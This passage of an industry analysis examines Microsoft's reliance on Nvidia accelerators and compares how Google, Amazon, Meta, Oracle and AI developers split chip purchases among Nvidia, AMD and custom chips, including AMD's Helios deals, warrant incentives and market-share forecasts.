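Maia's share is large by chip count but small by spending, because each chip is cheap. AMD does best on memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating tokens. Microsoft has a single supplier for training, however many Helios racks it buys. Spending is the right measure of Nvidia's importance as a business partner, but a poor measure of how a halt in Nvidia's deliveries would affect Copilot or a training run.

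None of these shares shows how easily Microsoft could move its work. A more useful definition of its dependence on Nvidia is the share of its AI work that it couldn't run on other chips within a given time and at an acceptable cost:

dependence = (work on Nvidia − work that could move) ÷ all work

Microsoft can move only as much work off Nvidia as it has tested on other chips, or as much as those chips have room for, whichever is smaller. Suppose it has 100 units of work, 75 of them running on Nvidia. Of those 75, 30 also have a tested version for AMD or Maia, but its AMD and Maia machines have room for only 5 more units. Microsoft then depends on Nvidia for 70% of its work. Porting another 20 units wouldn't change that, but adding room for another 15 would reduce it to 55%.

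While demand exceeds supply, Microsoft is unlikely to leave that much capacity idle. In an emergency, it could make room by pausing less valuable work, such as some internal research, but it would lose whatever that work would have produced. Over a year or two, it is buying enough accelerators that it could change the mix of its fleet through new orders alone. The size of that change would depend on how many extra chips AMD and Microsoft could get TSMC to make, and on how much memory Nvidia had already reserved.

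## How other large buyers are spreading their purchases

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's market share depends largely on how these five companies divide their purchases.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Google owned the most by this measure, mainly because of chips it designs itself, according to Epoch's breakdown by manufacturer. Microsoft was a distant second with just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents, according to an article about the estimates reposted on longform.social. Most of that was Nvidia hardware, with a little from AMD. Epoch leaves out Microsoft's Maia chips and Meta's in-house chips because the two companies make far fewer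 chips than Google and Amazon.

These totals will soon change a lot because new chips are so fast. An MI455X counts as about ten H100s, so Microsoft's Helios order would add nearly a fifth to the computing power it owned at the end of 2025, even at the lowest estimate of 65,000 GPUs. But a Rubin counts as nearly nine, and the 400,000 or more that Nvidia expects at Fairwater sites would double Microsoft's total.

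### Google and Amazon

Google trains and runs its Gemini models on its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Google therefore has an alternative to Nvidia for training, which Microsoft lacks. If Nvidia's deliveries stopped, Google could keep developing its most important models.

Google still buys Nvidia's GPUs, largely because cloud customers ask for them. Its Vera Rubin machines became generally available in the quarter to October, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reproduces Nvidia's announcement. But shipments of Google's own chip, the TPU, are growing much faster. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 8.0 million TPUs in 2027, up 134%, which implies about 3.4 million in 2026.

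Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and Google has since begun selling TPUs to outside customers, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese survey of Nvidia's competitors. Google, a large customer of Nvidia, therefore also competes with it to supply buyers such as Anthropic.

Amazon's Trainium chips also train large models, mostly Anthropic's. In October 2025 Amazon said it had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Anthropic was using for Claude. Revenue from all of Amazon's chips, including its Graviton CPUs and Nitro network chips, had passed $20 billion a year by early 2026, according to the broker GO Markets. Epoch says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is less confident about Trainium than about any other chip it tracks, because few analysts cover Trainium.

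According to the longform.social article, Amazon's computing power comes about equally from Trainium and AMD. "AMD" is almost certainly a mistake for "Nvidia", since Epoch AI (2026) attributes most of AMD's accelerator sales to Meta and Microsoft.

AMD did not name Google or Amazon among its Helios customers in July, although its list ended with "and others". Both companies already have their own chips as a second source. So far, AMD's rack has appealed mainly to cloud companies that have no chips of their own or whose chips can't train large models.

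### Meta and Oracle

Of the hyperscalers, Meta sources its accelerators most like Microsoft does. It buys mainly from Nvidia, also buys from AMD, and designs its own chip, MTIA, which mostly runs the models that choose which posts and advertisements users see. It trains its large language models on GPUs.

Meta's order from AMD is far larger than any estimate of Microsoft's order. In February 2026, Meta and AMD agreed on 6 gigawatts of accelerators, starting with a GPU that AMD is adapting to Meta's workloads. By late October, Meta had installed its first Helios racks and was testing them, with wider deployment due "in the near future", according to Dina (2026) in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*.

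Meta has also used AMD's accelerators more steadily than Microsoft, which skipped two generations of them. Because Meta mostly runs its own software, it has fewer customers who insist on CUDA.

Meta is also keeping Nvidia as a supplier. On 27 October, the day AMD announced that Helios was running at Meta, Meta said it would use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs and network equipment (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*).

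Oracle rents out other companies' accelerators, mostly Nvidia's, and doesn't design its own. Its Nvidia Vera Rubin racks were generally available by November. In October 2025 it said it would deploy 50,000 of AMD's MI450-series GPUs, starting in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 700 Helios racks, or $3.5 billion to $3.8 billion at prices reported in the press. Microsoft hasn't given a number for its first order.

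| Company | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main sources | Do its own chips train large language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | the most of the five | TPU, Nvidia | yes |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Nvidia, some AMD and Maia | no |
| Amazon | roughly 2.5 million | Trainium, Nvidia | yes |
| Meta | 2.25 million | Nvidia, AMD, some MTIA | no |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | Nvidia, some AMD | it has none |

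### The AI developers behind the orders

A cloud company often buys a chip because one large customer wants it. OpenAI rents most of its computing power on long contracts and uses mostly Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's agreements could change that mix considerably over the next few years.

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, with the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026. AMD saw potential for well over $100 billion in revenue over the following years, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call that November. The figure is plausible, since six gigawatts would power about 24,000 to 27,000 Helios racks, which would cost $122 billion to $147 billion at the prices reported in the press.

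A week after the AMD deal, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators from late 2026 to the end of 2029. The first chip is called Jalapeno, according to 虎嗅网. Kovar reported that OpenAI chose AMD's CPUs to run alongside its first custom accelerators, so AMD benefits a little from this project too.

Anthropic uses more kinds of accelerator than any of the hyperscalers. It runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and it was already using AMD's MI355X when it announced a much larger order on 22 July 2026. AMD will supply up to 2 gigawatts of Helios racks for training and serving Claude, and deployment of the first gigawatt will begin in the first half of 2027. At up to 245 kilowatts a rack, 2 gigawatts would power roughly 600,000 GPUs, at least three times the estimates for Azure.

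Anthropic's Tom Brown said that a range of hardware "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware". This is easier for Anthropic, which only has to port a small family of heavily used models, than for Azure, which has to support thousands of customers' models as well as its own.

| AMD's customer | Announced | Size | First deployment planned | Incentive announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | second half of 2026 | warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares |
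| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 GPUs at first, about 0.2 GW | third quarter of 2026 | none |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 GW | second half of 2026 | warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares; later, a $1 billion share purchase by AMD |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | not given | second half of 2026 | none |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | up to 2 GW | first half of 2027 | AMD to invest up to $5 billion |

AMD's agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic add up to 14 gigawatts. At the rate planned for 2027, about 3 gigawatts a year, AMD would need nearly five years to deliver everything. Much of the total depends on chips that AMD hasn't yet released.

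The orders may also overlap. If Helios racks that OpenAI rents from Azure count towards OpenAI's 6 gigawatts, adding up AMD's announced orders would count some racks twice.

### How warrants and vendor investments work

OpenAI's warrants let it buy AMD shares for one cent each. The first batch becomes available after its first gigawatt of purchases, and later batches follow as the total approaches 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, up to $600 for the last batch. OpenAI can sell the shares it receives if it wants cash.

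In effect, AMD gives the buyer a discount in shares. If AMD's share price were $200, 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, or 22% to 26% of the estimated cost of OpenAI's racks. At $600, they would be worth $96 billion, or about two thirds to nearly four fifths of the cost. A large order can push up AMD's share price, which increases the buyer's discount.

The warrants require no cash from AMD, but they reduce its existing shareholders' share of the company. AMD's adjusted earnings of $3.47 billion, or $2.09 a share, imply about 1.66 billion shares. If OpenAI and Meta earned all their warrants, they would together own about 16% of AMD.

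The cost is also easy to miss in AMD's results because the adjusted earnings that analysts usually quote leave it out. In the quarter to September, AMD recorded a change of nearly $1.1 billion in the value of what it owes customers under warrants (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). That equals about 45% of its net income for the quarter.

With an investment, the vendor buys shares in its customer. AMD gives Anthropic cash, Anthropic can spend it on AMD's racks, and AMD records the sale as revenue. AMD's $5 billion would cover 10% to 12% of the estimated cost of 2 gigawatts of Helios. AMD gets shares in return and may pay a fair price for them, so the investment isn't necessarily a discount. But Anthropic needs a great deal of capital, which gives a supplier that provides some an advantage. AMD will also adopt Claude widely among its engineers,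 so it becomes Anthropic's customer as well.

The investments in Meta are probably a much weaker incentive for it than AMD's warrants, because Meta could easily have found the money elsewhere. Nvidia is putting in $3 billion and AMD $1 billion, and Deutscher infers another $1 billion from Broadcom. Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion, and investors asked for about five times as many ordinary shares as it offered, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Dina.

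An order won with such incentives is weaker evidence that the buyer prefers the chip. A company that receives shares worth a quarter of the price may choose AMD's racks even if it thinks Nvidia's are better value before counting the shares. The same argument applies to Anthropic's commitment to Nvidia systems on Azure, which came with an investment from Nvidia.

A purchase that comes with warrants is still some evidence that the buyer expects the racks to be useful. The buyer has to find power and buildings for them and pay engineers to port its models, and the warrants don't refund the revenue it loses if the machines sit idle. OpenAI also earns its shares only as it keeps buying, so it can stop if the first racks disappoint. A new supplier may need to offer more at first simply because its first customers risk running into faults.

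Microsoft's announcement included neither warrants nor an investment, so its order looks like better evidence of what a buyer thinks Helios is worth. However, Microsoft may have negotiated an ordinary discount, which would have the same effect as warrants but would not appear in a press release. And if OpenAI can earn AMD shares by renting Helios racks on Azure, OpenAI's warrants may have helped create the demand that Microsoft is meeting.

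### Nvidia's and AMD's sales

Nvidia is still far larger than AMD. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion (about 93%) came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). AMD's data-centre revenue from July to September was $8.5 billion.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | late July to 25 October 2026 | July to September 2026 |
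| Total revenue | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Data-centre growth in a year | 110% | 97% |
| Forecast revenue for the next quarter | about $130 billion | about $17 billion |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was nearly 13 times AMD's. Nvidia's quarter ended about a month later, and adjusting for that extra month of growth, at a rate of a fifth per quarter, lowers the ratio to about 12.

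The gap is wider for accelerators alone. AMD's figure includes its server CPUs, and AMD doesn't expect its AI business to outsell them until the fourth quarter, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the November earnings call. AMD's AI revenue was therefore less than half of the $8.5 billion, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's total also includes CPUs and network equipment, but its new Vera Rubin systems alone brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to Shilov.

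AMD's data-centre revenue grew more slowly than Nvidia's over the year to autumn 2026, nearly doubling while Nvidia's more than doubled. This was mostly before Helios, though. For the coming quarter, AMD expects total revenue to grow by 27% from the previous quarter, while Nvidia expects about 12%, even though Nvidia's quarter has an extra week.

AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with server CPU revenue doubling and AI revenue growing even faster. It expects data centres to provide more than 80% of the total. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AMD has also secured more supplies to support this growth.

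If AMD's 2026 revenue is about $52 billion, these percentages imply data-centre revenue of at least $75 billion in 2027. That is less than Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the three months to October 2026.

### Are large buyers leaving Nvidia?

Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers are rising quickly. According to secwatch.observer, they were $60.1 billion in the latest quarter, while other data-centre customers, such as AI clouds and industrial companies, spent $47.5 billion, up 195%. Total data-centre sales grew 110%, which implies that hyperscalers spent about $35 billion a year earlier and have since increased their purchases by about 71%.

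Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%, but only because other customers' spending grew even faster. Hyperscalers also rent Nvidia machines from neoclouds, so their use of Nvidia hardware may have grown by more than 71%.

Nvidia's share of the market is harder to establish, because estimates measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Nvidia's share | Source |
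|---|---|---|
| "AI accelerator market", August 2026 | about 90% | 虎嗅网 |
| AI computing power, November 2026 | about 60% | Hindustan Times |
| High-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2026 | about 49% | calculated from DIGITIMES |
| The same, forecast for 2027 | 35% | DIGITIMES |

The 90% figure for Nvidia probably leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. GO Markets relays an estimate of about 10% for AMD, which would leave nothing for TPUs or Trainium if both figures describe the same market. If so, the 90% figure measures Nvidia's share against AMD and other companies that sell chips, and can't show whether Google is replacing GPUs with TPUs.

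Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) measures computing power, which is better for that purpose than DIGITIMES' count of units. DIGITIMES includes in-house chips but treats a TPU and a Rubin as equal. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, and it takes nearly four of these TPUs to match one Rubin. Newer TPUs will narrow the gap, but counting chips still understates Nvidia's share of computing power.

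The case that buyers are moving away from Nvidia rests mainly on custom chips. Bernstein expects these to gain market share as the industry's focus moves from training to inference, according to 新浪网's *机构：定制AI芯片或将占据更多AI加速器市场份额* (2026). DIGITIMES expects shipments of custom chips to overtake those of GPUs for the first time in 2027. Hendi Susanto of the investment firm Gabelli said in the 虎嗅网 survey that Amazon and Google had quite suddenly started selling their chips to other companies, though he also credited Nvidia with a strong ecosystem. GO Markets thinks the shift will affect Nvidia's pricing power rather than its near-term earnings.

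Bernstein expects inference to favour custom chips, but Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, argued in June that Nvidia was extending its dominance from training into inference. 虎嗅网 says Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital expenditure on Nvidia products. That seems too high for Google, whose computing power comes mainly from TPUs. However, Nvidia's share of Google's spending could be much larger than its share of Google's computing power, because Google pays roughly its suppliers' prices for TPUs but Nvidia's full margin on GPUs.

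Researchers outside the big companies have shifted little away from Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counted 472 mentions of AMD's accelerators in research papers in 2026, up from 251 in 2025, but found that Nvidia remained the default. Some of Azure's customers may therefore keep asking for Nvidia, but researchers' choices are a poor guide to what hyperscalers order.

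Both sides can be right, because a company's share can fall while its sales rise. The table shows 2026 figures calculated from the growth rates DIGITIMES gives.

| Millions of accelerators | 2026 | 2027 forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.7 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Other GPUs, probably mostly AMD's | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Google's TPUs | 3.4 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Other custom chips | 3.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
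| Total | 15.8 | 26.0 | 10.2 |

Under DIGITIMES's forecast, Nvidia's share of units would drop by nearly 14 percentage points, even though it would ship 1.4 million more chips. Nvidia forecasts 75% revenue growth for its 2028 financial year, which covers nearly the same period. To reach that with the shipments DIGITIMES expects, it would have to earn about 50% more per accelerator, through higher prices, larger chips and more network equipment. Otherwise, either Nvidia's forecast is too high or DIGITIMES's is too low.

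The forecast's largest figure could also be too high. DIGITIMES warns that shortages of memory, circuit boards and the materials inside chip packages may limit shipments in 2027, and these shortages are a particular risk to a plan to more than double TPU output.

Hyperscalers are getting a growing part of their new capacity from sources other than Nvidia, but as a group they are not buying less from Nvidia, and none of the five has announced a cut. Custom chips would account for nearly 80% of the growth in units in 2027, and GPUs from companies other than Nvidia for about 7%. Nvidia's share is falling mainly because its largest customers are designing their own chips. In Microsoft's case, Maia 300 contributes more to this than Helios does.
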